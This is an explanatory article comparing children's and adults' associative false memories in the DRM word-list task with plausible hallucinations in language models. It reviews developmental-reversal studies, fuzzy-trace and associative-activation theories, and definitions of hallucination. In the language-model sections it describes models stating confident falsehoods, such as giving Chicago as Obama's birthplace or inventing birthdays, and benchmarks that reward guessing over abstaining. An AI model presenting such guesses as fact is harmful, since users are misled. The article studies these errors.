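# Do False Memories in People and Plausible Errors in Language Models Grow with Knowledge?

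## What are associative false memories and plausible hallucinations?

A false memory is a memory of something that did not happen. Some false memories come from outside, as when an interviewer's leading question plants a detail in a witness's memory. Associative false memories come from the person's own knowledge of which things go together. For example, someone who hears a list of words about bedtime may remember a bedtime word that was not on the list. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make rather similar errors, which researchers call hallucinations. They produce false statements that fit the question well and present them as fact. Some associative false memories become more common between early childhood and adulthood, and researchers usually attribute this to growing knowledge. Language models also tend to contain more knowledge as developers make them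 larger, which raises the question of whether their plausible errors also become more common.

### The DRM task

In the Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) task, an experimenter reads out a list of related words, such as bed, rest, awake, tired, dream, wake, night, blanket, doze, slumber, snore, pillow, peace, yawn and drowsy. Many listeners later remember hearing *sleep*, which was not on the list. The missing word that all the others relate to is called the critical lure. James Deese published the first version of the task in 1959, and Roediger and McDermott later revived it.

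Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, began by reading six lists of 12 words each to 36 students, at one word every 1.5 seconds. After each list, the students had two and a half minutes to write down the words they remembered, with instructions not to guess. After all six lists, they took a recognition test in which they rated each of 42 words from 1 (sure it was new) to 4 (sure it had been on a list). A rating of 3 or 4 counts as a hit for a studied word and a false alarm for an unstudied one.

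| Type of word | Number on the sheet | Rated 3 or 4 | Rated 4 ("sure") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied | 12 | 86% | 75% |
| Critical lure | 6 | 84% | 58% |
| Weakly related to a list | 12 | 21% | near 0 |
| Unrelated | 12 | 2% | near 0 |

The students said yes to only 2% of unrelated words, so they weren't simply saying yes to everything. Their recall errors were also selective. They wrote down the critical lure for 40% of the lists, but any other unstudied word for only 14%.

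A second experiment tested whether words like *sleep* simply feel familiar, whatever people have just heard. The test sheet included some critical lures whose lists the student had never heard, and students accepted 16% of those. They accepted 72% when they had heard the list, and 81% when they had also tried to recall it. This experiment used longer lists, including the *sleep* list above, and false recall rose to 55%. Roediger and McDermott also asked students whether they could relive hearing each word or merely knew that it had occurred. For lists they had recalled, students claimed to relive 72% of the critical lures they accepted, the same proportion as for words that had been on the lists.

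Nearly all the lists in the first experiment were among Deese's most effective, so these rates don't estimate how unreliable memory is in general. Some of Deese's other lists, such as one built around *butterfly*, never produced the lure.

### Errors that rise with age

Much of the evidence suggests that adults make fewer memory errors than children, as most people would expect. Rosendaul, Su and Ceci (2023), in *Normative developmental vs. reverse developmental trends in memory distortion*, cite an earlier count of 18 published experiments, 15 of which found that accuracy rose with age and suggestibility fell, with preschoolers doing worst. But suggestibility is a readiness to accept false information from someone else, and nobody suggests anything in a DRM task. Coburn, Dogra and colleagues (2021), in *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm*,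 note evidence that errors people generate themselves and errors they pick up from others may have separate mechanisms. Children who are easier to mislead are therefore not necessarily more likely to falsely remember *sleep*.

A developmental reversal is an increase in false memory with age, where false memory would usually decrease. For example, it would be a reversal if six-year-olds accepted four out of ten critical lures and adults accepted seven (the numbers are invented). The adults could still do better on the rest of the test, with more hits and fewer false alarms to unrelated words. Because a reversal concerns only one kind of error, it can occur while memory improves overall.

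The usual explanation of why this might happen distinguishes two kinds of memory record. A verbatim trace holds the exact item and its surface details, and a gist trace holds the meaning that items share. In an example from Rosendaul and colleagues, someone who had a Coke at lunch may keep a verbatim trace of the Coke and a gist trace of a cold, fizzy drink. The verbatim trace helps that person reject the idea that the drink was a Sprite, but the gist trace fits a Sprite just as well.

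### Where a language model's answers come from

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next word in a huge body of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical values that determine its predictions. The size of a model usually means its number of parameters. These parameters store some of the information in the training text, which is called parametric knowledge. If a user asks where Barack Obama was born, the model has to answer from parametric knowledge unless the prompt also contains the answer, for example in a pasted biography.

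One model can be better than another at recalling facts but worse at sticking to a source document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested these abilities separately. One set of questions asked for facts that appear in Wikipedia, without outside help, and another asked for long answers that had to stick to a document in the prompt. OpenAI's o3 scored 57% on the first and 36% on the second, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 31% and 70%. So a finding about how errors change with model size in one setting may not carry over to the other.

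### What counts as a hallucination

For the comparison with memory, a hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact, but researchers often use the word much more loosely. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Many papers count any wrong output as a hallucination, and some count the answer "I don't know".

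Whether an answer counts as an error can depend on whether it is judged against the prompt or the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives an example in which the prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, the user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. That reply is correct about the world but contradicts the prompt. Researchers often separate errors that contradict the prompt from errors that contradict the training data or the world. The world is the natural standard for questions that a model answers from its parameters.

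Abstentions, where the model declines to answer or says it does not know, should be counted separately. Otherwise a change in willingness to guess can be mistaken for a change in knowledge. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini gets slightly fewer right but far fewer wrong, because it often abstains. Counting only right answers would favour o4-mini.

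### Plausible errors and unrelated errors

"Plausible" is hard to define here. Kim and colleagues point out that current models are so fluent that nearly everything they write looks plausible on the surface, so they use confidence as their test instead. But the DRM lure is special because it is related to what people studied, not because they are confident about it. A comparison with false memory therefore needs a category of error that is also defined by relatedness to what was learned.

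Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, supply a good pair of examples. A model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The right answer is Honolulu, but Obama has strong ties to Chicago, and the two names often occur together in the text that models learn from. This is a plausible error: it fits the topic and type of the question, and it is related to the subject. The same model, given the name Brenda Johnston, about whom it knows nothing, offers "Portland". That is an unrelated error. Portland is at least a city, so the answer is a blind guess rather than nonsense, but nothing about Brenda Johnston led to it. (Nonsense, such as "born in the city of Thursday", is an unrelated error too.)

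This definition is stricter than the one other writers use. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes hallucinations in general as plausible falsehoods. In its opening example, a model was asked to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. Each date is plausible as a birthday, but none has any evident connection with Kalai, so under the stricter definition they are guesses, like the Portland example.

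Cheang and colleagues sorted real errors by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the place where the answer forms, then measuring how far the model's predictions moved. They counted an error as associated with the subject if the predictions moved more than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. This method doesn't rely on anyone's opinion about what is related to what. But the threshold is strict enough that some correct answers must fall below it, and some errors with a real but weaker link to the subject are presumably counted as unassociated.

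### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that better models make "more plausible" errors can mean at least three things: plausible errors become more numerous, they become a larger share of all errors, or each one becomes harder to detect. To see how these differ, suppose a small model and a large one answer the same 100 questions, with no abstentions.

| | Small model | Large model |
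|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 40 | 80 |
| Unrelated errors | 45 | 8 |
| Plausible errors | 15 | 12 |
| Plausible errors as a share of all errors | 25% | 60% |

The share of errors that are plausible has more than doubled, yet their number has fallen from 15 to 12. The large model makes fewer errors of both kinds, but the unrelated ones have fallen by a larger proportion. Anyone who compared only the wrong answers from the two models would wrongly conclude that users meet plausible errors more often with the large one.

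The table doesn't measure detection, which needs a separate test. Suppose a fact-checker catches every unrelated error and a third of the plausible ones, whichever model made them. The checker catches 50 of the small model's 60 errors (83%) and 12 of the large model's 20 (60%). The rate is lower for the large model because a larger share of its errors are plausible, not because its plausible errors are harder to catch. For the third claim to be true, the checker would have to do worse on the large model's plausible errors than on the small model's, catching, say, only 2 of the large model's 12. Ten errors would then go undetected with either model, so the large model's greater accuracy would not reduce the number of undetected errors.

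An unrelated error can also be hard to catch. A reader who has never heard of Brenda Johnston has no more reason to doubt Portland than any other city.

The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) shows how easily the claims can be confused. It contrasts modern models with older n-gram models, which predicted each word from only the few before it and often produced obvious nonsense. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, gives the example of a model that uses only the previous two words, and so cannot determine whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind". Mistakes are harder to spot in fluent modern text, but this contrast is about detection, and it compares different technologies rather than models of different sizes. It doesn't establish whether plausible errors have become more numerous.

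Developmental reversal in people is a claim of the first kind. *Working Memory Beats Age*, a study of children's false memories for emotional events, describes it as an increase in errors with age, in which younger children recall or recognise fewer critical lures than older children and adults. The experimenter sets the number of critical lures on the test sheet, so when everyone gets the same sheet, a higher rate of false alarms to those lures also means more false alarms.

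Even when false-alarm rates stay the same, the share of false alarms that are to critical lures changes with the mix of words on the test. At the rates Roediger and McDermott found in 1995, the average student made about eight false alarms on the recognition test, and about 65% of them were to critical lures. If the test had contained twice as many weakly related words, with the same rates, that share would have dropped to about 49% without any change in anyone's memory.

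A strict parallel in language models therefore requires the larger model to make a larger number of plausible errors than the smaller one on the same questions. The invented large model does not. It would if all 20 of its errors were plausible, since the number of plausible errors would then rise from 15 to 20 even as total errors fell from 60 to 20.

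## Do false memories of related words increase with age?

False memories of related words increase with age in most DRM experiments, but psychologists long expected the opposite. *Developmental Reversals in False Memory* (Brainerd, Reyna and Ceci, 2008) describes earlier research that found people become less prone to memory distortion between early childhood and young adulthood. Expert witnesses relied heavily on that pattern in cases involving children's testimony.

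Young children also seemed likely to form false memories in the DRM task. Someone who thinks of *sleep* while listening to the bedtime list must later work out whether they heard the word or only thought of it, and young children are poor at tracing where a memory came from. Holliday, Reyna and Brainerd (2008) explain in *Recall of details never experienced* that if related words come to mind about as readily at six as at 12, while the ability to trace memories keeps improving, then false memories should decline with age.

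Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna, psychologists at Cornell University, predicted a rise instead. The distinction between verbatim and gist traces comes from fuzzy-trace theory, which they developed. If people remember *sleep* because they stored the words' shared meaning, then children who don't notice that meaning should be less likely to remember it.

### The first experiments

Brainerd, Reyna and Forrest tested the prediction in *Are Young Children Susceptible to the False-Memory Illusion?* (2002) by giving children and young adults recall and recognition tests on DRM lists. *Story contexts increase susceptibility to the DRM illusion in 5-year-olds* (Dewhurst, Pursglove and Lewis, 2007) summarises the results. Five- and seven-year-olds hardly ever recalled the critical lures, and five-year-olds accepted fewer lures on recognition tests than 11-year-olds and young adults did. Many of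 the words the young children wrongly recalled were unrelated to the list's theme.

The recognition result is more informative than the recall result. Young children recall few words, so they have few chances to include the lure, but on a recognition test every child has to answer yes or no to every lure.

Not every experiment supported the prediction. Dewhurst and colleagues also describe an experiment by another team, published in the same year, in which false recognition did not change with age. After adjusting for how much people recalled overall, that team found that five- and seven-year-olds recalled more critical lures than adults did. But the team's lists had only seven words instead of the usual 12 or 15, and its adults had far fewer false memories than the adults in the Cornell experiments. The lists may have been too short to produce many false memories in adults.

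### How large is the rise?

Holliday and colleagues' experiment is one of the more solid ones because it tested 400 pupils in five age groups. Each pupil heard six lists of 14 words. After each list, the pupils spent a minute colouring in shapes and then had two minutes to recall the words.

| Age | Studied words recalled | Critical lures recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 22% | 21% |
| 9 | 45% | 31% |
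| 11 | 43% | 42% |
| 13 | 54% | 57% |
| 15 | 53% | 53% |

The seven-year-olds recalled the lure for about one list in five, and the 13-year-olds for more than half. These figures are averages across variations of the plain DRM task. Half the pupils learned the theme of each list beforehand, and every pupil heard three of the lists three times. Naming the theme increased false recall and repeating the list reduced it by a similar amount, so the averages are probably close to what the plain task would have given.

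The choice of lists matters more. Holliday and colleagues used lists that produce the most false recall in adults, so a typical list would probably mislead fewer than 57% of 13-year-olds. Rates at a given age also vary a lot between experiments. For example, the seven-year-olds in the 2002 experiments recalled almost no lures. The direction of the change with age is much better established than its size.

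It's also unclear when the rise stops. In the table it is over by 13, but McGuire, London and Wright (2015), in *Developmental Trends in False Memory Across Adolescence and Young Adulthood*, found that it continued. They played six lists to 245 people aged 11 to 21, and estimated that a 15-year-old would recall 30% of the lures and a 20-year-old 42%. Curves that could level off fit the data no better than a steady increase did.

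However, McGuire and colleagues recruited the under-18s from summer camps and the older participants from university psychology courses. The students may differ from the campers in education or in how hard they try on memory tests, which could explain some of the apparent rise after 18. The link with age was also fairly weak, with a correlation of 0.22, so many younger participants recalled more lures than many older ones.

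On recognition tests, the raw figures can understate the rise in false memories with age. Dewhurst and colleagues read eight lists to children aged five, eight and 11, and tested them after each one. The five-year-olds accepted 50% of critical lures, the eight-year-olds 69% and the 11-year-olds 66%. But the five-year-olds also accepted 20% of unrelated words, while the eight-year-olds accepted 11% and the 11-year-olds 1%. The five-year-olds presumably accepted some of the lures because they were more willing to say yes to any word.

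A common correction subtracts the rate at which children accept unrelated words from the rate at which they accept lures. The difference is 30 percentage points at age five, 58 at eight and 65 at 11, so the false memories that depend on the list roughly double. The correction is crude because it assumes that children are equally ready to guess on both kinds of word. Still, it rules out one objection to developmental reversal, that older children accept more lures because they say yes more often overall.

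### Do children's false memories follow the adult pattern?

Younger children might have the same kind of false memories as adults, only less often. Alternatively, their false memories might arise in a different way. To find out, Brainerd, Forrest and colleagues (2006), in *Development of the False-Memory Illusion*, studied children from six to 14, some of whom had learning disabilities. They looked for six effects that are well known in adults:

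- **List strength:** some lists produce many more false memories than others.
- **Recall inflation:** trying to recall a list makes people more likely to accept its lure later, as in Roediger and McDermott's second experiment.
- **Delayed inflation:** false memories become more common as time passes.
- **Delayed stability:** false memories hold steady while memory for the studied words fades.
- **Thematic intrusion:** when people recall other words that were not on the list, those words tend to fit its theme.
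- **True–false dissociation:** memory for studied words and memory for lures can change independently.

Brainerd and colleagues predicted that young children and children with learning disabilities would not show these effects, because they thought both groups were less likely to connect the meanings of the words on a list. The results fit this prediction.

Including children with learning disabilities makes this a better test than comparing ages alone. Older children differ from younger ones in many ways besides age, such as years of schooling and experience with tests. If 14-year-olds with learning disabilities lack the adult pattern, age alone can't produce it. But the comparison doesn't isolate the ability to connect meanings, because children with learning disabilities may also differ from their classmates in attention or vocabulary, and either could affect how they take in a list.

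### Does the difference last?

Most DRM experiments test people within minutes, whereas a witness may have to remember something for months. Coburn and colleagues reviewed 40 articles in which researchers tested memory for the same lists after different delays. They found that memory for studied words declined fairly consistently, but results for critical lures were mixed. In one experiment, people recalled five lists either immediately, a week later or three weeks later. Correct recall fell over that time, but false recall didn't. In another, both fell within a week, although correct recall fell faster at first. Results were even less consistent on recognition tests than on recall tests.

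Only a few of these experiments compared children of different ages, but two of them show that the age difference lasts for at least several days. In one, six- and 11-year-olds studied eight DRM lists and took a recognition test, then a second test two or three days later. The 11-year-olds had more false memories on both tests. In the other, eight-year-olds had more false memories than five-year-olds both immediately and after a week.

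It is harder to say whether the gap grows over time. Coburn and colleagues write that false memory increased after a delay in the 11-year-olds but not in the six-year-olds, which would widen the gap. But they also write that false memory declined over the same two or three days. Both could be true if, for instance, the increase appeared only for some of the lures, but it would be unwise to rely much on the reported increase.

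*Are Children's False Memories More Persistent than their True Memories?* (1995) reported three experiments with results consistent with the idea that five- and eight-year-olds sometimes forget false memories more slowly than true ones. So young children may have fewer false memories of this kind but may not lose them any faster.

### More false memories, but better memory

In the experiment by Holliday and colleagues, correct recall more than doubled between the ages of seven and 13, so the increase in false memories does not show that memory gets worse as children grow up. Dewhurst and colleagues report enough detail to work out whether the extra false memories outweigh the extra correct ones.

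Across the eight lists, each child in Dewhurst and colleagues' experiment answered yes or no to 112 studied words, 16 critical lures and 40 unrelated words. There were two lures per list because the researchers also left out a second word closely linked to the theme. Multiplying these numbers by the average rates gives the results for a typical child at each age.

| | Age 5 | Age 8 | Age 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
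| Studied words accepted, out of 112 | 68 | 80 | 90 |
| Critical lures accepted, out of 16 | 8.0 | 11.0 | 10.6 |
| Unrelated words accepted, out of 40 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Total false alarms | 16.0 | 15.4 | 11.0 |
| Critical lures as a share of false alarms | 50% | 72% | 96% |
| Correct answers to all 168 words | 64% | 71% | 80% |

Overall accuracy rises from 64% for the five-year-old to 80% for the 11-year-old, yet false alarms to critical lures also increase, which is a developmental reversal in the strict sense. The 11-year-old still makes fewer false alarms in total because nearly all of those to unrelated words have gone.

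However, that conclusion depends on the mix of words in the test. Two thirds were studied words, and fewer than a tenth were critical lures. If the test had contained equal numbers of studied words and critical lures, and no unrelated words, children responding at the same rates would have scored 56% at five, 51% at eight and 57% at 11. Guessing would give 50%. So the older children were much better at telling studied words from unrelated ones, but hardly any better at telling studied words from lures.

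This helps explain a finding in the 2008 review, where Brainerd, Reyna and Ceci write that the rise in false memory sometimes comes with a net loss of accuracy. Adults can be less accurate than children on a test with enough lures, or good enough ones, but they will look better on a test with few lures. Neither score is the true accuracy of their memory, and it isn't obvious which mixture of test items best resembles everyday life.

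The results for recall are similar. In Holliday and colleagues' experiment, seven-year-olds recalled about three studied words per list and 15-year-olds about seven. Both groups recalled roughly one critical lure for every 14 or 15 studied words they recalled. Leaving aside other mistakes, the older pupils therefore recalled more words with about the same accuracy.

McGuire and colleagues found that between the ages of 11 and 21, older participants recalled more studied words and more critical lures, but fewer other wrong words. Correct recall had the strongest correlation with age, at 0.51, compared with 0.22 for the lures and −0.17 for the other errors.

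Holliday and colleagues tested whether, within each age group, people who recalled more studied words also falsely recalled more lures. Among nine-year-olds, correct and false recall had a modest correlation of 0.28. In the other four groups the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.10, which is close to zero. So although correct and false recall both increase with age, a 13-year-old who recalls more studied words than other 13-year-olds is hardly more likely to recall the lures.

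Adults may still retain the information that a lure is new. *Developmental Reversals in False Memory* (2018), which shares its title with the 2008 review but presents new results, reports that adults are more likely than children to say wrongly that they have met a lure before. But adults are more accurate when asked whether the lure is new but similar to something they have met. Whether memory for a lure improves or worsens with age therefore depends on what people have to decide about it.

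### Beyond the standard lists

The false memories that increase with age are of words related in meaning. Dewhurst and Robinson (2004), in *False Memories in Children*, compared the words that children of different ages wrongly recalled from DRM lists. Many of the five-year-olds' mistakes were based on sound, and they were more likely to recall words that rhymed with the studied words than unrelated words. Eight-year-olds were about equally likely to recall rhyming words, unrelated words and words that fitted the theme. Among 11-year-olds, words that fitted the theme were the most common mistake.

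Holliday and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which Holliday and Weekes gave children some lists of words with related meanings and others of words that sounded alike. False memories increased with age for the lists of related meanings and decreased for the lists of similar sounds. A theory that older children simply remember more of everything, true or false, would not explain the decrease.

DRM lists are unusual because all the words are associated with a single missing word. Brainerd and Reyna therefore tried lists that mixed several categories, such as animals, furniture and men's names, with unrelated filler words. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research Shows Children Less Prone to False Memories than Adults*, they tested first, fifth and ninth graders, who are roughly six, ten and 14. Older pupils were more likely to say they had heard a new word from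 one of the categories. These mixed lists are closer to ordinary experience, since the things people see at a farm or in a furniture shop belong together without all being associated with one missing item.

Similar mistakes occur with pictures. Rosendaul and colleagues describe an experiment that included a photograph of a waiter mopping up water beside a customer's table. Some people later believed they had also seen a photograph of the customer spilling the glass. Older children and adolescents made this mistake more often than younger children, who were less likely to infer what had caused the puddle.

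With stories, the trend can reverse. Dewhurst and colleagues turned each of their eight DRM lists into a short story and read the stories to a separate group of children. The list for *doctor*, for example, became a story about a sick girl called Sally that mentioned a nurse, a prescription, a stethoscope and a surgeon but never used the word *doctor*.

| Critical lures accepted | Age 5 | Age 8 | Age 11 |
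|---|---|---|---|
| After hearing lists | 50% | 69% | 66% |
| After hearing stories | 81% | 63% | 65% |

The stories made little difference to the older children. But the five-year-olds accepted far more lures after stories than after lists, and more than the older children did. They accepted only 8% of unrelated words after stories, against 20% after lists, so they weren't just saying yes more often. Dewhurst and colleagues think the stories made the theme obvious, and that the five-year-olds were then less able than the older children to reject words that fitted it.

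The jump from 50% to 81% compares two groups of only ten children, since at each age ten heard the lists and ten others heard the stories. The difference was statistically significant, but the exact figures could easily change in a larger sample. Even so, the result suggests that five-year-olds are not generally resistant to false memories based on meaning. They may have an advantage only when they have to find the theme of the material themselves.

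Brackmann, Sauerland and Otgaar reported in 2019 that adolescent eyewitnesses were more likely than children or adults to pick an innocent bystander out of a line-up. This fits a developmental reversal only between childhood and adolescence, since adults made fewer of these errors than adolescents. Picking a face from a line-up also depends on more than the meaning of an event, so there is no strong reason to expect these errors to change with age in the same way as false memories of word lists.

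### How consistent is the evidence?

In 2008, Brainerd, Reyna and Ceci described increases with age as the rule for false memories based on connections in meaning, relying mostly on several experiments published in the previous five years. In 2012, Brainerd and Reyna reviewed 38 articles about age and the DRM task. According to McGuire and colleagues' summary of that review, 92% of the articles included at least one experiment in which false memories increased with age.

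That proportion is impressive, but "at least one" is a generous standard, since an article with three experiments counts in favour even if two of them found nothing. The figure also doesn't show the size of the rise. The 2012 review does give the level reached by young adulthood, with averages of 54% for false recall and 76% for false recognition on lists whose words are strongly associated with the lure.

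Of the 54 studies McGuire and colleagues counted in the articles they discussed, only six included anyone between 12 and adulthood. Most compared children with university students. The estimate of when the rise stops therefore depends heavily on two experiments with teenagers, one by Holliday and colleagues and one by McGuire and colleagues.

Much of the work also came from the same few people. Brainerd and Reyna worked on the 2002 and 2006 experiments, the experiment with 400 pupils, and the 2008 and 2012 reviews. They had predicted the rise from their own theory, and they chose lists and procedures suited to testing it. This makes experiments by other people especially valuable, though it isn't a reason to distrust Brainerd and Reyna's results.

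Teams led by Dewhurst, in Britain, and McGuire, in the United States, both found that false memories increased with age on ordinary DRM lists. Otgaar, Howe and colleagues (2016), in *The Malleability of Developmental Trends in Neutral and Negative Memory Illusions*, add less direct support from four experiments on false memories caused by suggestion. People watched a video and then received false details that fitted its theme, and older participants were more likely to accept them. These groups were also modest in size, with 23 children aged six or seven, 30 aged 11 or 12, and 32 adults in the first experiment.

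Researchers who disagree about why false memories of related words increase with age still agree that the increase occurs. Howe and Otgaar, for example, think that false memories arise when one idea automatically activates others in a person's network of associations, rather than from a separate gist trace. Yet in *The Counterintuitive Course of False Memory Development During Childhood* (2022), they accept that older children and adults are more prone to these errors.

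Rosendaul and colleagues reached the same view of DRM experiments in 2023. Their review is less independent because Stephen Ceci co-wrote both it and the 2008 review. Both recent publications draw on existing experiments and are not replications, so they show that the finding is still widely accepted but add little evidence for it.

A large new experiment could settle several of the open points. It would need to use the same lists and procedure at every age from five to adulthood, include lists beyond those known to mislead adults, and test far more than ten children in each group. The choice of lists matters because researchers originally developed most of them from adults' associations, although Holliday and colleagues cite one team that still found a rise in false memories with age when it used lists generated by children.

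## How does growing knowledge produce more false memories?

The usual explanation of the age trend is that older children know more about how things are related, so they notice the theme of a list and later mistake a word that fits it for one they heard. Fuzzy-trace theory makes this explanation more precise. To test whether knowledge is the cause, researchers need experiments that vary what people know instead of only comparing age groups.

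### Fuzzy-trace theory

According to the theory, someone who hears the bedtime list stores verbatim traces of the words and gist traces of their theme at the same time, and can later retrieve either kind without the other.

Liu and Brainerd (2026), in *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model*, describe verbatim and gist traces as having opposite effects on false memory, because verbatim traces help people reject a lure while gist traces encourage them to accept it. For words that were on the list, both kinds of trace favour the right answer.

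Some independent evidence suggests that verbatim and gist memory are separate kinds of memory. Liu and Brainerd describe experiments in which repeating the words on a list strengthened verbatim memory but left gist unchanged, while adding more members of a category strengthened gist. Verbatim traces also become inaccessible sooner than gist traces.

Verbatim and gist memory both improve between early childhood and adulthood, but gist memory takes longer to mature. A five-year-old may know what *bed*, *pillow* and *dream* mean without connecting them, whereas an adult connects them almost at once and forms a gist trace that *sleep* fits perfectly. The adult also remembers the actual words better, which helps them reject *sleep*. Whether false memories rise or fall with age therefore depends on which improvement has the larger effect.

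### A worked illustration

A simplified version of an equation in Liu and Brainerd's paper shows how this could work. Let V be the probability that a person rejects a lure by remembering the words that were really on the list. If that fails, G is the probability that the person accepts the lure because it fits the gist. If that fails too, b is the probability that the person guesses "yes". Then:

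False-alarm rate for lures = (1 − V)(G + (1 − G)b)

An unrelated word doesn't fit any gist or bring any studied words to mind, so its false-alarm rate is b. The values below are invented.

| | Child | Adult | Adult with excellent verbatim memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim rejection (V) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Gist acceptance (G) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Guessing (b) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| False alarms to lures | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
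| False alarms to unrelated words | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The child's false-alarm rate for lures is 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 0.30. The first adult is twice as good at verbatim rejection and guesses half as often, yet makes more false alarms to lures because gist acceptance (G) is so much higher. If G had stayed at 0.3, the adult's rate would be 0.20.

In the last column the reversal disappears. The adult notices the theme just as often but usually remembers the actual words well enough to reject a word that only fits the theme. With these numbers, the adult does better than the child once V exceeds about 0.63. Greater knowledge therefore makes false memories more likely only if the ability to check a memory against the original words doesn't keep pace.

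The illustration shows that a reversal is possible under the theory, but it is a weak test because the formula has three adjustable numbers and could fit a fall in false memories with age as easily as a rise. The theory is more convincing if changes in knowledge produce the errors it predicts.

### Associative-activation theory

Associative-activation theory explains the same trend without a separate record of the theme. *An Associative-Activation Theory of Children's and Adults' Memory Illusions* (Howe, Wimmer and colleagues, 2009) proposes that each word directly activates others in a person's network of associations. *Bed*, *pillow* and *dream* all activate *sleep*, until the person can't distinguish it from the words on the list. As children grow, they acquire more and stronger links, and activation spreads faster and with less effort. *The Development of Automatic Associative Processes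 and Children's False Memories* (Wimmer and Howe, 2009) found that between the ages of five and 11, children became better and faster at producing a meaningful associate for a word. In Howe's earlier experiment, *Children (but Not Adults) Can Inhibit False Memories* (2005), children told to forget a list could suppress their false memories of it, whereas adults in similar experiments could not, which also suggests that children's associations are less automatic. Both theories make false memories depend on what people know, so evidence that knowledge matters supports both.

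### Lists made from children's own associations

Researchers usually build DRM lists from adults' word associations. If *slumber* doesn't make a four-year-old think of *sleep*, the child may avoid the false memory simply because the list doesn't match the child's associations.

Carneiro, Albuquerque and colleagues (2007), in *Analyzing False Memories in Children With Associative Lists Specific for Their Age*, dealt with this by building separate lists for each age group from associations given by people of that age. All groups had the same 16 critical lures, and the total strength of the associations was almost the same for children and adults. Their first experiment tested 320 Portuguese speakers.

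| | Age 3–4 | Age 7–8 | Age 11–12 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical lures recalled | 9% | 21% | 25% | 24% |
| Critical lures accepted on recognition test | 52% | 57% | 56% | 60% |
| Unrelated words accepted | 16% | 3% | 2% | 3% |

False recall more than doubled between the youngest group and the seven- and eight-year-olds, then hardly changed. On the recognition test, the raw increase in false recognition was small, but the youngest children also accepted far more unrelated words.

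The lists had eight words for the youngest children and 15 for adults, and longer lists usually produce more false memories, at least in adults. Carneiro and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 32 children aged three or four and 32 aged 11 or 12. Every child heard four lists, one short and one long based on each age group's associations. The table gives the share of critical lures they recalled.

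| Source and length of list | Age 3–4 | Age 11–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Younger children's associations, 8 words | 31% | 34% |
| Younger children's associations, 12 words | 31% | 31% |
| Older children's associations, 8 words | 19% | 47% |
| Older children's associations, 12 words | 22% | 50% |

Both age groups had more false memories when the list matched their own associations. The age difference almost disappeared on the younger children's lists but was 28 percentage points on the older children's lists. This is good evidence that knowledge affects false recall, because the same child recalled more or fewer lures depending on whose associations the list reflected. However, the figures are rough, because each comes from 32 children who heard one such list each, and the recognition test showed no reliable difference between ages or list types.

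Suitable lists reduce the age trend but don't remove it. When each group heard lists based on its own associations, the older children still recalled about half the lures and the younger ones under a third. Wimmer and Howe count three studies, including this one, that used children's own associations. They report that in all three the trend shrank but false memories still tended to increase with age. So what children know explains only part of the rise. The rest may depend on how readily they use that knowledge, whether by connecting the meanings of the words in a list, as in fuzzy-trace theory, or by activating associations automatically.

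### Telling children the theme

If young children have fewer false memories because they miss the theme, then telling them the theme should increase their false memories, and by more than it does for older children, who would have noticed the theme anyway. Howe and colleagues reviewed several tests of this prediction and found conflicting results.

In one experiment, Brainerd and colleagues told children beforehand that the words would have similar meanings. This increased false memories more among six- and 11-year-olds than among 14-year-olds, as fuzzy-trace theory predicts. But when Holliday and colleagues named the theme, false recall rose by similar amounts at all ages from seven to 13. Howe found in 2006 that naming a category, such as animals, before a list of its members didn't increase false recall in children aged five to 11. In two experiments, Howe and colleagues gave half the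 participants cues to the theme and again found no effect on false memories. The strength of the association between the list words and the lure mattered at every age.

Howe and colleagues also question what the successful experiments show, because they find it unclear why telling children to look for a theme should help those who have trouble finding one. The instruction may only remind children to use associations they already have. The failed experiments aren't decisive either, because a list of animals has such an obvious theme that even a five-year-old may not need the label. Supplying the theme is therefore a weaker test of the role of knowledge than it first appears.

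### Measuring what children know

Ceci, Papierno and Kulkofsky took a more direct approach in *Representational Constraints on Children's Suggestibility* (2007). They first measured how closely four- and nine-year-olds related different items. Twelve children compared the items three at a time, and the researchers converted their answers into maps that placed similar-seeming items close together. These children and others of the same ages then heard a story, which Rosendaul and colleagues describe as about a class trip to a zoo.

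Hritz, Royer and colleagues (2015) report in *Children's suggestibility research* that, two days after the story, the researchers gave the children false information about several of the things in it. Some days later, they asked the children what the original story had contained. The closer the false item was to the real one on the map, the more often children accepted it, and this distance predicted errors better than age did.

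The nine-year-olds were more likely than the four-year-olds to report predators or arachnids that hadn't been in the story, because only the nine-year-olds grouped some of the story's animals in these categories. The four-year-olds made more errors with other items. They were more likely to confuse milk with a fizzy drink, because they thought of both mainly as things to drink, whereas the nine-year-olds placed milk closer to cheese and butter. Younger children also knew *Sesame Street* characters better and were more suggestible about them.

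This is the most persuasive evidence that knowledge matters, because the researchers used children's own judgements to predict which errors would increase with age and which would decrease. A general improvement in memory, or a greater willingness to say "yes", couldn't explain both the increases and the decreases. Its main weakness as evidence about DRM false memories is that the errors came from someone else's suggestions. The maps also came from only 12 children.

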